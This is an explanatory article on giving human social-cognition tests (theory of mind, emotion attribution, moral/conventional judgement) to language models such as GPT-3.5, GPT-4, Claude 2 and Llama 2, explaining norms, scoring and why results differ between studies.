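# Testing language models on theory of mind, emotion attribution and moral judgement against human norms

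## What the tests measure and what a human norm is

Social cognition is noticing what other people feel, working out what they believe or want, and responding appropriately. Psychologists measure it with standard tests, many of them short stories followed by questions. Since 2022 researchers have given the same kinds of stories to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and compared the models' scores with people's.

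Most of the tests were developed long before language models, either in research on children or in hospitals. Henry, von Hippel and colleagues (2016) note in *Clinical assessment of social cognitive function in neurological disorders* that DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, made social cognition one of six core components of neurocognitive function, alongside memory and executive control. Comparisons between models and people have mostly covered three parts of social cognition: theory of mind, emotion attribution and the moral/conventional distinction.

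### Three abilities

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want, know or intend, and to use this to explain their behaviour. The classic test is a story about a false belief. For example, Nadia leaves her bicycle in the shed and goes to work. While she is out, her brother moves it to the garage. Where will Nadia look for it when she gets home?

The right answer is the shed. Someone who ignores what Nadia believes and reports where the bicycle is will say "the garage". If the brother hadn't moved the bicycle, that person would have answered correctly too, and the test couldn't have distinguished them from someone who considered Nadia's belief. Test designers usually add a control question (where is the bicycle now?) to check that the test-taker followed the story.

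Harder versions test what psychologists call a second-order belief, a belief about somebody else's belief. Suppose Nadia saw the move from the bus window and her brother didn't notice that she saw it. The test-taker has to say where he expects her to look. Faux pas stories are harder still. A character says something awkward or hurtful without knowing the fact that makes it so, and the test-taker has to spot the blunder, recognize that the speaker meant no harm, and say how the listener feels.

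Emotion attribution is naming what another person feels from a description of their situation. A test item might say that Tomas lives alone and hears footsteps in his kitchen in the middle of the night, then ask what he feels. Since people answer in their own words, the scorer needs a list of acceptable ones. Blair and Cipolotti (2000), in *Impaired social response reversal*, used 67 such stories and accepted any word for the intended emotion, so "angry", "annoyed" and "irritated" all counted for an anger story. Many clinical tests of emotion use photographs of faces instead, which is a different task.

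The borders between these abilities are not sharp. A faux pas story requires judgements about both a belief and a feeling. Trognon, Koïdé and colleagues (2026) point out in *A multidimensional normative framework for fine-grained social cognition assessment with the BCS* that researchers still disagree about whether a well-known test with photographs of eyes measures theory of mind or an advanced form of emotion recognition.

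The moral/conventional distinction separates acts that people judge wrong in themselves from acts that they judge wrong only because a rule forbids them. Suppose one bank clerk shoves a colleague down the stairs and another comes to work in a bathing suit. Most people disapprove of both, so testers ask whether each act would be all right if the bank had no rule about it and the manager said it was fine. People then accept the bathing suit but still judge the shove wrong. Testers may also ask whether the act would be wrong in another country, how serious it is, and why it is wrong.

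Elliot Turiel devised this test in the 1970s to challenge the view of Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg that small children see all rules alike. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, he was right about the children, most of whom draw the distinction by their fourth birthday, at least for schoolyard cases such as hitting and chewing gum. The entry treats as open whether the distinction holds across cultures in the form he gave it. Turiel tied moral wrongs to harm, injustice and violated rights, but in studies by Berniūnas and colleagues, participants gave the "moral" pattern of answers to acts they themselves called harmless. The acts in those studies included cleaning a toilet with the national flag. A test designer who labels an act "conventional" in advance is therefore relying partly on local opinion.

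### What the tests were built for

Theory of mind research began in 1978, when David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. Developmental psychologists then asked the same question about children. The main finding, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, is that children in every culture studied go from consistently wrong answers on false belief stories to consistently right ones, typically in the preschool years. In the 1980s, Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith tested autistic children with a false belief story, and many failed even though their general mental age was high enough to pass.

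Clinicians wanted to use the tests to find out what had gone wrong in an adult. Blair and Cipolotti's study describes J.S., a 56-year-old electrical engineer who became violent after an injury to the front of his brain and never expressed regret about the nurses he hit. His IQ was average, and he scored 24 out of 24 on a set of advanced theory of mind stories. On the emotion stories, he recognised happiness and sadness in 12 out of 14 each, but fear in only one of nine, anger in none of ten and embarrassment in none of twenty. Ten healthy men averaged 8.8 for fear, 7.2 for anger and 13.5 for embarrassment.

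J.S. knew which acts society forbids, but he rated breaches of convention almost as serious as moral wrongs and held that every such breach would still be wrong if no rule existed. A simple count of "wrong" answers would have missed that his moral judgements were too strict, and a single total for social cognition would have hidden the whole pattern. This is why clinicians prefer a battery, a set of tests that they give together and score separately. One Italian clinical battery, which appears in *The Role of Amygdala in Self-Conscious Emotions*, includes tests of theory of mind, emotion attribution and moral judgement, along with a test of social norms.

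The other main use of these tests is in diagnosing dementia. Some forms, especially the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia, can damage social behaviour early. *International consensus for the assessment of social cognition in neurocognitive disorders*, by Dodich, Panzavolta and colleagues, reports that a panel of 22 specialists recommended social cognition tests for routine diagnosis. The paper also found 21 studies that measured how accurately such tests identify patients. For the behavioural variant, emotion recognition and theory of mind tasks identified patients with good to excellent accuracy.

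None of these purposes requires a test that can tell a socially gifted adult from an ordinary one. A story can separate three-year-olds from six-year-olds, or J.S. from his neighbours, even if nearly every healthy adult gets it right. Bland, Roiser and colleagues (2016) note in *EMOTICOM* that theory of mind tasks are valuable in people with overt impairment but typically insensitive to differences among healthy adults. For their own battery, they wrote ambiguous social scenes with no right answer to measure how far people choose to use information about other minds. A language model's high score on the older tests therefore rules out certain failures but gives little information about whether the model is better than most people.

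### Reading a score against a norm

A raw score means nothing until somebody knows what other people get. A norm, or normative data, is the distribution of scores in a human reference sample, and there are two common ways to place one score in it. The percentile is the percentage of the sample with the same score or a lower one. The z-score measures the distance from the average in standard deviations, the standard deviation being a measure of how widely scores spread:

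z = (score − mean) / standard deviation

On an invented test of 20 questions, the reference sample averages 16 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 2. A woman who gets 13 right has z = (13 − 16) / 2 = −1.5. If the scores follow the bell-shaped normal curve, about 7% of people score that low or lower, which puts her near the 7th percentile. Clinicians call a result impaired if it falls below a cut-off, usually the score that about 95% of healthy people reach. Here the cut-off is z = −1.64, or 12.7 questions, so her score of 13 would not count as impaired, but a score of 12 would.

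If the questions were easier, 56 of every 100 people in the sample might get all 20 right, while 31 get 19, ten get 18 and three get 17. The mean would be 19.4 and the standard deviation about 0.8. This is a ceiling effect, the loss of information when most test-takers get nearly every item right. The test can't rank the 56 people with perfect scores, and the best possible result is z = 0.75, however able the person. Someone who misses two items has z = −1.75, which the normal curve would put at the 4th percentile, below the cut-off, even though 13 people in 100 score that low or lower.

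This is the main reason Trognon and colleagues prefer percentiles, which need no assumption about how scores are distributed. A ceiling effect can also be limited to part of a test. In their French sample, scores for recognising joy and disgust were at the ceiling, but those for anger and fear were not. Blair and Cipolotti's ten healthy men averaged 8.8 out of 9 on the fear stories, while their embarrassment scores ranged from 7 to 18 out of 20. One rule of thumb, which *Assessment of Sensory Processing and Executive Functions in Childhood* applies to a questionnaire about children, is that a ceiling effect exists when more than 15% of people get the maximum score.

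One example of a norm table is the one for the Faux Pas Test in *Mini-SEA*, a study of French-speaking Quebecers aged 50 and over. The table is based on 168 people. The median score is 32 out of 40, so healthy adults typically miss several points, and the 5th percentile is 25. On a shorter version with a maximum of 22, a single point separates the 75th percentile from the 99th. The table's verbal labels also distinguish low scores more finely than high ones. Percentiles below 2 are labelled extremely low, 2 to 8 below average, 9 to 23 low average, and 24 and above within the normal range. A person with 31 points and a person with 40 therefore get the same label, which is reasonable in a clinic because neither needs treatment.

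The choice of cut-off depends on which errors are more acceptable. According to *Creating cognitive normative data for rural Indian population*, the 5th percentile separates impaired from healthy people more clearly but may be too conservative for screening, while the 25th, at about z = −0.7, produces more false positives. The 15th, at about z = −1, lies between them. The same score can therefore count as impaired in one study and not in another.

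A norm depends on its reference sample as much as on the arithmetic. The French battery's norms come from between 129 and 175 adults, depending on the subtest. The researchers screened volunteers for neurological and psychiatric history and dropped a few whose totals fell more than three standard deviations below the mean, so the norm describes healthy people and excludes some of the lowest scorers. Whether age and schooling also affect the norm seems to depend on the test. Isernia, Rossetto and colleagues (2024), in *The 36-Item Yoni Task*, tested 318 healthy people on theory of mind and found that both factors predicted scores, so they published correction grids. The Quebec study found no such link for faux pas stories, and Trognon and colleagues found theory of mind stable across age groups. A language model has no age or years of schooling, so where a norm table has separate rows for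 these, whoever scores the model has to choose a row.

Reliability is how far a score stays the same when the tester repeats the test or makes trivial changes to its wording. Bland and colleagues checked it by testing 42 of their 200 volunteers a second time. Validity is how far a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it. The dementia studies give evidence that a test is valid for one conclusion about one kind of test-taker. Applying that evidence to a language model assumes measurement invariance, which means that the test relates to the ability in the same way for both kinds of test-taker.

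### Giving the test to a language model

The tester writes a prompt for the model, a text containing the story, the question and often an instruction about the form of the answer. The model computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software turns these scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them and adds it to the text. The process repeats until the answer is complete. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers.

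A setting called temperature controls how much the model's answers vary between runs. The software divides each token's score s by the temperature T, making the token's probability proportional to exp(s/T). Suppose that after Nadia's story "shed" has a score of 2, "garage" has a score of 1, and these are the only candidates. The model answers "shed" 73% of the time at T = 1 and 88% of the time at T = 0.5. At a setting of 0, the software always takes the most likely token, which makes the answers nearly repeatable but doesn't show how close the second choice was.

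Within one conversation, the model receives all the earlier questions and answers along with each new question, so its reply to the third story can affect its reply to the ninth. Testers therefore start a new conversation for each run, meaning each complete administration of the test. Several runs show how much the score varies by chance. The standard deviation across runs reflects randomness in the model's replies, so it is not interchangeable with the standard deviation in a human norm, which reflects differences between people.

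In 2022 Maarten Sap and colleagues and, separately, Sean Trott and colleagues tested GPT-3, which OpenAI had released two years earlier, with questions about characters' beliefs. ChatGPT came out that November. In February 2023 Michal Kosinski of Stanford University circulated a paper in which he gave false belief stories to a series of models and compared their results with children's. Within weeks Tomer Ullman of Harvard replied with results from similar stories with small changes. Later that year Zohar Elyoseph and colleagues gave ChatGPT a scale of emotional awareness and compared its score with published norms for the general population.

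## One clinical battery given to four models, step by step

In *Challenging large language models' "intelligence" with human tools*, Loconte, Orrù and colleagues (2024) gave an Italian clinical battery to four chatbots and scored the replies as a clinician would score a patient's. The chatbots were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2, all released between November 2022 and July 2023. Newer models have long since replaced them, so the scores are now only of historical interest. The study is still worth following closely, because another Italian team gave ChatGPT two of the same tests about a year later and got a very different result on one of them.

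M. Prior, S. Marchi and G. Sartori published the battery in 2003, and Giuseppe Sartori also co-wrote the 2024 study. Researchers still use the battery with patients. Alfeo, Taurisano and colleagues (2026) gave it to people with mild cognitive impairment. *Moral decision-making in real and sacrificial contexts*, their paper, includes sample items from each part.

### The four parts

The theory of mind test has 13 short stories. In one, Mrs Bianchi is walking home late at night, afraid of robbers. A man steps out of the shadows to ask her the time, and she begs him to take her purse and not to hurt her. The test-taker says whether the man would be surprised, then explains why Mrs Bianchi said this. Other stories involve pretending, lies, white lies, jokes, sarcasm, persuasion and a double bluff.

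The emotion attribution test has 58 stories: ten each for happiness, sadness, fear and anger, twelve for embarrassment, and three each for disgust and envy. In one story, Simone's paintings come last in a competition, and the accepted answers are "sad", "disappointed", "sorrowful" and "distressed". Someone who answers "humiliated" gets no point, although many painters would feel that way.

The third part covers 25 social situations. In one, Giovanni takes his lunch to the park on a hot day, undresses completely and eats his sandwich naked. The test-taker rates each behaviour as normal, somewhat strange, quite strange or extremely strange. The scorer counts how many normal behaviours (up to 15) and violations (up to 25) the test-taker recognised, and adds up the strangeness ratings for the violations (up to 75).

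The last part tests the moral/conventional distinction with 12 things children do at school. Six are moral violations, such as smashing the school piano with a hammer, and six break a convention, such as walking out in the middle of a lesson. For each act, the test-taker says whether it is right, how serious it is from 0 to 10, whether it would be right in a country with no rule against it, and whether it would be right if the teacher allowed it. The answers to the last two questions are combined into a single score out of 12 for each kind of act.

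### Running and scoring the battery

Loconte and colleagues used this battery as one of eight tests to examine abilities that depend on the front of the brain. They worked in Italian, the language of the norms. They typed in the instructions given to human test-takers, without sample answers, then presented one item at a time and recorded every reply. They used GPT-3.5 through the ChatGPT website, in the version before OpenAI's update of 30 January 2023. They report a temperature of 0.75 for Llama 2.

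The researchers counted the correct answers to multiple-choice questions, and the person giving the test judged free-text answers by the original criteria. They compared each score with the cut-off from the battery's norms, which for theory of mind is 12 out of 13. Some of the eight tests call for a correction for age and schooling. For these, the researchers used the correction with the largest penalty, so that a model would not score in the normal range merely because they had assumed it was old or unschooled.

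GPT-3.5's results were as follows.

| Score | GPT-3.5 | Maximum | Cut-off | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | 9 | 13 | 12 | Impaired |
| Sadness | 10 | 10 | 6 | Normal |
| Fear | 10 | 10 | 8 | Normal |
| Embarrassment | 9 | 12 | 8 | Normal |
| Disgust | 3 | 3 | 2 | Normal |
| Happiness | 9 | 10 | 10 | Mildly impaired |
| Anger | 10 | 10 | 6 | Normal |
| Envy | 3 | 3 | 1 | Normal |
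| Normal behaviour recognised | 13 | 15 | 13 | Normal |
| Violations recognised | 21 | 25 | 22 | Mildly impaired |
| Severity of violations | 50 | 75 | 45 | Normal |
| Moral acts: not allowed | 6 | 6 | 6 | Normal |
| Moral acts: severity | 46 | 60 | 39 | Normal |
| Moral acts: not allowed without a rule | 12 | 12 | 11 | Normal |
| Conventional acts: not allowed | 6 | 6 | 5 | Normal |
| Conventional acts: severity | 17 | 60 | 20 | Impaired |
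| Conventional acts: not allowed without a rule | 12 | 12 | 6 | Normal |

(The published table gives 35 as the maximum for violations, but that is a misprint: the article's own text gives 25.)

Four of the 17 scores fall below the cut-off, two of them by a single point. The happiness cut-off is a perfect score, so one wrong answer puts a score below it. F.F., the patient in *The Role of Amygdala in Self-Conscious Emotions*, also got 9 out of 10 on happiness, and his examiners counted it as a pass. The theory of mind result is harder to attribute to one unlucky answer, since GPT-3.5 got four stories wrong and only one error is within the norm.

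The moral scores are harder to interpret than the verdicts suggest. GPT-3.5 rated the conventional violations at less than 3 out of 10 on average and the moral ones at nearly 8. The low figure counts as impaired on this battery, yet the moral/conventional distinction would predict that a walkout is rated much less serious than a smashed piano. GPT-3.5 drew no distinction between the two kinds of violation when asked about them in the absence of a rule. If its score of 12 means what the label indicates, it judged every conventional violation to be wrong even where no rule forbade it. J.S., the patient from the previous section who became violent after a brain injury, gave the same answer, and his examiners took it as a symptom. The battery's cut-off only catches low scores, so here the answer counts as normal. Italian adults may not treat these acts as purely conventional either, since the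 20 healthy controls of Alfeo and colleagues averaged 10.6 out of 12 on the same score.

### Three other profiles

Loconte and colleagues give their verdicts on the other three models in the article and put those models' raw scores in a supplement. GPT-4 reached all 17 cut-offs. But on the Tower of London, a planning puzzle with beads and pegs, it scored only 8 out of 36, one point more than GPT-3.5, and the researchers rated both as severely impaired.

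Claude 2 passed theory of mind, all the social situations and all the moral questions, but its anger score was impaired and its sadness and envy scores were mildly impaired. GPT-3.5 had full marks on all three emotions but failed theory of mind. The researchers had expected the two models to perform alike because a public ranking based on users' votes placed them at about the same level. The models did perform similarly on most of the seven tests outside social cognition.

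Llama 2 was mildly impaired in theory of mind and in recognising anger. It also fell below the cut-off for recognising normal behaviour but passed on recognising violations, the reverse of GPT-3.5's result. A test-taker who readily calls behaviour strange will catch violations but misjudge some normal behaviour, while one who is slower to do so will show the opposite pattern. The two models may therefore differ in how readily they call behaviour strange rather than in how well they know social rules. Language is another possible cause, since only 0.11% of Llama 2's training text was Italian and it sometimes answered with invented hybrids such as "apologizzare". The researchers suggest that it may have been translating into English and back, but they did not test this.

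Each model took the test only once, so we can't tell how many of these differences would appear again on a second run. The researchers did repeat one subtest, on spotting absurd sentences, from another of the eight tests, using a more elaborate prompt. GPT-3.5's score fell from 6 out of 14 to 2, though both scores count as impaired.

### The same stories in L'Aquila

*Does ChatGPT have a typical or atypical theory of mind?* (Attanasio, Mazza and colleagues, University of L'Aquila, 2024) compared ChatGPT with people who had taken the same tests in person. Fifty-one autistic people took both the theory of mind test and the emotion test, while two separate groups of 54 typical people took one test each. Participants were in their early twenties on average. The typical groups were mostly women and the autistic group mostly men.

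The team used the 22 January 2024 version of ChatGPT-3.5 and the 26 and 27 February versions of ChatGPT-4. They opened one chat for each test and entered the stories one after another. On the emotion test, the first replies were too vague to score well, so after each one the researchers asked ChatGPT to be as precise as possible about the emotion and scored only the follow-up reply. Three members of the team coded the replies and discussed disagreements until all three agreed.

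| Group or model | Theory of mind (of 13) | Emotion attribution (of 58) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical people (average) | 11.5 | 40.2 |
| Autistic people (average) | 9.5 | 35.2 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 11 | 31 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 13 | 38 |

On theory of mind, ChatGPT-4 did significantly better than the autistic group, and neither ChatGPT version differed significantly from the typical group. On emotions, ChatGPT-3.5 did significantly worse than the typical group, although its score of 31 is only 1.2 standard deviations below that group's average. The battery's norms set a cut-off of 12 for theory of mind, so ChatGPT-3.5's score of 11 would count as impaired, but so would the typical group's average.

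ChatGPT-3.5 failed two theory of mind stories in different ways. In the persuasion story, Mrs Rossi tells Giuseppe that she will have to drown her kittens if nobody takes them. ChatGPT-3.5 described this as an attempt to persuade him but did not give a definite answer on whether it was true. It then discussed shelters, neutering and the ethics of threatening animals. In the double bluff, Simon, a notorious liar, tells Max that Max's racket is under the bed. ChatGPT-3.5 answered that Simon was lying, but concluded that Max might look under the bed anyway. The right answer is the closet, because Max knows that Simon is a liar. The autistic participants also found these two stories the hardest, with 47% failing the persuasion story and 39% the double bluff.

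Attanasio and colleagues examined how ChatGPT answered as well as whether it was right. They found both versions wordy, repetitive and often off the point, and thought this style broke philosopher Paul Grice's rules of cooperative conversation: say enough but not too much, stick to the evidence, be relevant, be clear. Typical participants usually wrote a single sentence, for instance that Mrs Rossi was lying so that Giuseppe would take a kitten. The researchers saw a resemblance between ChatGPT and autistic participants, some of whom added irrelevant details or stayed very close to the literal text. These observations are weak evidence about social understanding. The team judged style by reading the answers, without counting anything, and lists this among the study's limitations. The people also answered with paper and pencil, which encourages brevity, whereas ChatGPT had no length limit.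 Its additions, such as advice about neutering cats, may be the result of training on users' preference for thorough answers.

ChatGPT's wordiness matters more for the scoring. Even when asked to be precise, it often named at least three emotions at once, such as fear, sadness and anger, or answered with states like fatigue, shock and a sense of betrayal.

### Are the items the same?

There is strong evidence that both teams used the same stories. Both cite the 2003 battery and describe 13 theory of mind stories and 58 emotion stories, with the emotion stories divided among the seven emotions in exactly the same way. This emotion set is distinctive, since the English one that Blair and Cipolotti used had 67 stories and none about disgust or envy.

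The theory of mind stories also match in content. Members of the L'Aquila group had used the test before, in Mazza, Pino and colleagues (2021), *Qualitative Differences in Attribution of Mental States to Other People*. Mazza and colleagues quote answers about Emma, who holds a banana to her ear and tells her friend it is a telephone. *The Role of Amygdala in Self-Conscious Emotions* gives the same scene as an example from the 2003 battery. Mazza and colleagues also put all 13 stories in an online appendix, so readers can compare them with the prompts in Loconte and colleagues' supplement. Loconte and colleagues state that the battery was not available on the web, which the appendix seems to contradict.

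The same stories may have been scored differently in the two studies. In L'Aquila, an explanation could be right without mentioning anyone's mental state. When Giovanni sees Chiara's huge dog and tells her she has an elephant, "because the dog is big" earns the point, as does "he made a joke". Loconte and colleagues say the models should consider the characters' mental states in this task. If their scorer required explanations to mention those states, GPT-3.5's 9 and ChatGPT-3.5's 11 could reflect similar answers scored by different rules.

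### Fifty-four or thirty-one

The seven emotion scores that Loconte and colleagues report for GPT-3.5 add up to 54 out of 58. Attanasio and colleagues report 31 for a later version of the same product on what appear to be the same stories.

Random variation between runs can't account for the difference of 23 between the two totals. If each answer were an independent draw with about a 73% chance of being right, the average of the two results, the standard deviation of one total would be √(58 × 0.73 × 0.27), or about 3.4, and that of the difference between two totals would be about 4.8.

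The gap is also uneven across emotions. In L'Aquila, ChatGPT-3.5 made most of its errors on anger, envy and sadness, though GPT-3.5 had earlier got all 10 anger stories, all 3 envy stories and all 10 sadness stories right. ChatGPT-3.5 got no envy story right. The L'Aquila paper shows the other single-emotion scores in a chart, but its significance test results for anger match what a score of 2 out of 10 would produce. With that score, anger and envy together would account for 11 of the 23 points in the gap.

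Attanasio and colleagues suggest that language models are biased towards positive feelings, and that attributing emotions may be harder for them than inferring thoughts. The earlier scores suggest the opposite in both cases, so it isn't clear that there is a weakness to explain. GPT-3.5 scored perfectly on every negative emotion except embarrassment, its only emotion score below a cut-off was for happiness, and it failed theory of mind.

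**Model date.** About a year separates the two versions, and OpenAI kept revising the model behind the website. An update could have made the replies longer and vaguer. But ChatGPT-4 also did poorly in L'Aquila. The seven emotion cut-offs add up to 41. GPT-4 passed all seven in the earlier study, so it scored at least 41, whereas ChatGPT-4 scored 38 in L'Aquila. Either OpenAI's updates had made both models worse, or something about the L'Aquila procedure lowered both scores.

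Human results make **the list of accepted words** a serious candidate. The table below compares the cut-offs and GPT-3.5's scores with the scores of three groups of people. Alfeo and colleagues report proportions, which are converted here to numbers of stories.

| Emotion (stories) | Cut-off | GPT-3.5, Loconte and colleagues | Typical people, Attanasio and colleagues | Healthy controls, Alfeo and colleagues | Patient F.F. |
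|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness (10) | 6 | 10 | 6.3 | 5.2 | 5 |
| Fear (10) | 8 | 10 | 8.0 | 8.3 | 10 |
| Embarrassment (12) | 8 | 9 | 8.1 | 7.1 | 10 |
| Disgust (3) | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 1 |
| Happiness (10) | 10 | 9 | 8.1 | 5.9 | 9 |
| Anger (10) | 6 | 10 | 5.3 | 3.9 | 9 |
| Envy (3) | 1 | 3 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 3 |
| Total (58) | 41 | 54 | 40.2 | 34.8 | 47 |

Healthy young adults in L'Aquila and healthy older adults in Bari both averaged less than the sum of the cut-offs. F.F., who had damage to both amygdalae and whose examiners found him impaired on sadness and disgust, scored higher than either group. Laboratories probably differ in which words they accept, with L'Aquila and Bari being stricter, since F.F. is unlikely to have been better at attributing emotions than the average healthy person. This evidence is not conclusive, because the samples differ in age and the norms are two decades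 old. But if a strict list of accepted words lowered people's scores in L'Aquila, it also lowered ChatGPT's.

**The scorers.** A list of accepted words is not enough to score a reply that names several emotions. If a model answers that Simone will feel disappointed, frustrated and perhaps a little angry, a scorer who looks for any accepted word would give the point, but one who wants a single emotion might not. Loconte and colleagues do not state a rule for such replies. They used three coders in L'Aquila but do not report how often the coders agreed before discussing the replies. When six psychologists in the study by Mazza and colleagues sorted explanations of the theory of mind stories into three categories, their agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. That is good but still means some disagreement, and those explanations came from people, whose answers tend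 to be short.

Attanasio and colleagues added the request for precision to help ChatGPT. It may have helped, but it may also have lowered scores, because a model that has just answered "angry" and is then asked to be more precise may switch to "betrayed" or "frustrated", which a strict scorer would reject.

All 58 emotion stories went into one conversation, so by the last story the model's input contained 57 earlier requests for precision and all its previous replies. The model could have started listing three emotions early on and then repeated that pattern. Loconte and colleagues presented the items one at a time but do not say whether they started a new chat for each.

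Most of this could be checked without running a model again. Loconte and colleagues published their prompts, the models' replies and the scores, and Attanasio and colleagues offer their raw data on request. The same people could score both sets of replies against one list, with the replies mixed together and their sources hidden. If the gap nearly closes, the list or the scorers caused it. If it remains, the replies themselves differ, and the L'Aquila transcripts could help explain why. Scoring ChatGPT's first reply to each story as well as its second would show the effect of the request for precision. If errors became more common as the chat went on, that would suggest the chat history caused them, although the order of the stories could produce the same pattern.

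The model's date is the only cause that can't be isolated using the saved replies. Isolating it would require running both versions of GPT-3.5 with the same prompts and a fresh chat for each story, but both teams used a website where each update replaced the previous version.

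## Testing theory of mind: five story tests and the faux pas errors

The two Italian studies gave each model each test once, so they could show which stories a model got wrong but rarely why. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the largest version of Llama 2 each of five tests 15 times, and gave each test to about 50 people. GPT-4 did well on everything except the faux pas stories. The researchers then wrote new versions of those stories to find out why.

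### The five tests

The false belief stories work like the one about Nadia's bicycle. In a matching set of control stories, the character who stays behind moves a different object, so the absent character's belief is still true.

The irony stories end with a remark that the speaker may or may not mean. For example, Pavel looks out at the rain on the morning of his garden party and says, "Perfect weather." The test-taker says whether Pavel believes this. In the matching version, the sun is shining and Pavel means what he says. To get both right, the test-taker has to compare the remark with the situation.

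In the hinting task, the test-taker explains what a character means by a hint. For example, someone who sits near a closed window and says it's a bit hot probably wants the other person to open it. An answer counts only if it gives both the meaning of the remark and the action the speaker wants. Clinicians normally ask a follow-up question when the first answer is incomplete. Strachan and colleagues left this out, which made the task stricter than the clinical version.

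In the strange stories, the test-taker has to explain why a character says or does something that isn't literally true. One story is a version of the double bluff that ChatGPT-3.5 failed in L'Aquila. Jim is looking for a ping-pong paddle, and his brother Simon tells him to try under the bed. The test-taker is told that Jim will look in the cupboard and only has to explain why. Saying that Jim knows Simon always lies and therefore believes the opposite earns two points. Saying only that Simon lied and that Jim has to check both places earns one, and saying that Jim will look under the bed earns none.

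The faux pas stories come from a test for children. In one, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round and says, "Oh, those curtains are horrible." The test-taker answers four questions. The first two are whether anyone said something they should not have said, and what it was. The third checks a fact in the story. The fourth, which is the key question, is whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new. The right answer to the last question is no in every story.

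Under the original rules, a test-taker passes a story only by answering all four questions correctly. Strachan and colleagues scored only the last answer, because a sizeable minority of people answered no to the first question. These people reasoned that the speaker hadn't known and so had done nothing wrong, which is a view about blame and doesn't suggest that they misunderstood the story. According to the supplement to *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), people scored lower under the original rules but still did better than both GPT models and worse than Llama 2.

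### Results on the five tests

Each run was a new chat containing all the stories of one test. The team used the ChatGPT website for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in April 2023, and tested Llama 2 that October and November. Five researchers scored the answers. When two of them scored the same answer, they agreed more than 95% of the time.

The human sample for the five tests was 250 native English speakers aged 18 to 70, recruited online. Another 1,657 people took part in follow-up experiments, bringing the total to 1,907. The team excluded another 13 people who hadn't answered the questions or seemed to have used a language model. The sample has no cut-off scores and no breakdown by age or schooling, so it isn't a clinical norm.

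To compare a model with people, the researchers ranked all the scores on a test together and calculated an effect size:

r = Z / √N

Z measures how far the model's ranks differ from what chance would produce, and N is the number of runs and people combined. By a common rule of thumb, an r of 0.1 is small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. A large r means the runs consistently ranked above or below the people, even if their scores differed by only a point or two.

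The table therefore also gives the typical difference in score. The article labels this figure Z, but it doesn't fit the formula. In each of these comparisons, it corresponds to a whole number of stories or points.

| Test (maximum) | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Ceiling | Ceiling | Ceiling |
| Irony (12) | Better: difference 0, r = 0.32 | Worse by 2, r = 0.64 | Worse by 5, r = 0.70 |
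| Hinting (10) | Better: difference 0, r = 0.32 | No significant difference, r = 0.06 | Worse by 2, r = 0.57 |
| Strange stories (16) | Better by 2, r = 0.60 | No significant difference, r = 0.24 | Worse by 2, r = 0.41 |
| Faux pas (10) | Worse by 4, r = 0.55 | Worse by 8, r = 0.72 | Better by 1, r = 0.44 |

People and models both got nearly everything right on the false belief test, so the researchers calculated no effect size for it. They report that GPT-4 exceeded human levels on irony and hinting, but the typical difference on both tests is zero. Many people must also have had perfect or nearly perfect scores, and GPT-4 came out ahead because it made fewer mistakes. Its lead on the strange stories is larger, at two points out of 16.

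The hinting result also differs between studies. Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models*, compare it with an earlier study by Brunet-Gouet and colleagues, in which GPT-4 averaged around 67%, about the level of people with schizophrenia and well below healthy adults, who score about 80%. Strachan and colleagues found a score near 100% for what was nominally the same model.

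GPT-3.5 judged every sincere remark correctly and made all its irony test mistakes on ironic ones, so it tended to take remarks literally. Llama 2 made mistakes on both kinds. Including both kinds of story makes this difference visible. GPT-3.5 also did worse on the early stories in a chat than on the later ones. To check whether the early stories were harder, the researchers reran the test with the ironic stories in random order, and the effect remained. The model's answers on irony evidently depended on the stories and answers already in the chat. A similar check on the faux pas test found no effect of position.

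### Lisa and the curtains

Both GPT models recognised that the listener in a faux pas story would be hurt, and sometimes explained at length why. They went wrong on the last question, about what the speaker knew. When asked whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new, GPT-4 replied that it was "unclear from the story". Nearly all the errors were like this, and only 2 of 349 responses said that the speaker did know.

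Taken literally, GPT-4's reply is correct, because the story never states what Lisa knew. Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* records that one referee had the same reaction to another story, in which Uncle Tom tells people who have made him an apple pie that he doesn't like apple pie. The referee thought Tom might have known the pie was apple and assumed that they had forgotten his tastes. Something similar had happened to someone close to the referee, with a banana cake. The referee found it "highly questionable" to penalise a non-committal answer.

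The researchers replied that the pie story was one of the most disputed in the set, with 78% of people giving the expected answer. They replaced it in the paper with the curtains story, for which 92% of people gave the expected answer. This made the paper's example clearer but didn't change the test. Their better argument is that people almost never said there was too little information. Most people who didn't give the expected answer gave a different definite answer, so ambiguity in the stories can't account for the difference between people and GPT-4. The researchers considered three explanations for that difference, which may or may not be a failure of theory of mind.

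The first possible explanation was that the models may have been unable to infer that Lisa didn't know. To make that inference, a test-taker has to assume that friends don't usually insult a purchase they know is new, which the story doesn't state.

Another possibility was that GPT-4 could produce the right explanation but ranked it no higher than the alternatives. The researchers named this hypothesis after Buridan's ass, which starves because it can't choose between two equally attractive bales of hay. Some of GPT-4's answers did mention, as one of several options, that the speaker might not have known.

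The third explanation was excessive caution, or "hyperconservatism". GPT-4 might have rated the speaker's ignorance as the most likely reason for the remark but not committed to that answer because the text didn't confirm it.

### Asking what is more likely

These explanations predict different answers to a reworded question. The researchers gave the GPT models the same 15 stories (ten published and five new), but asked whether the speaker more likely knew or didn't know. A model that couldn't make the inference should still fail. An undecided one should say that both were equally likely, while an overly cautious one should now get the answer right.

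GPT-4 gave the right answer every time. GPT-3.5 also improved greatly, though it needed a follow-up question on about 3% of items and failed to recognise the faux pas on about 9%. Strachan and colleagues concluded that both models had been too cautious.

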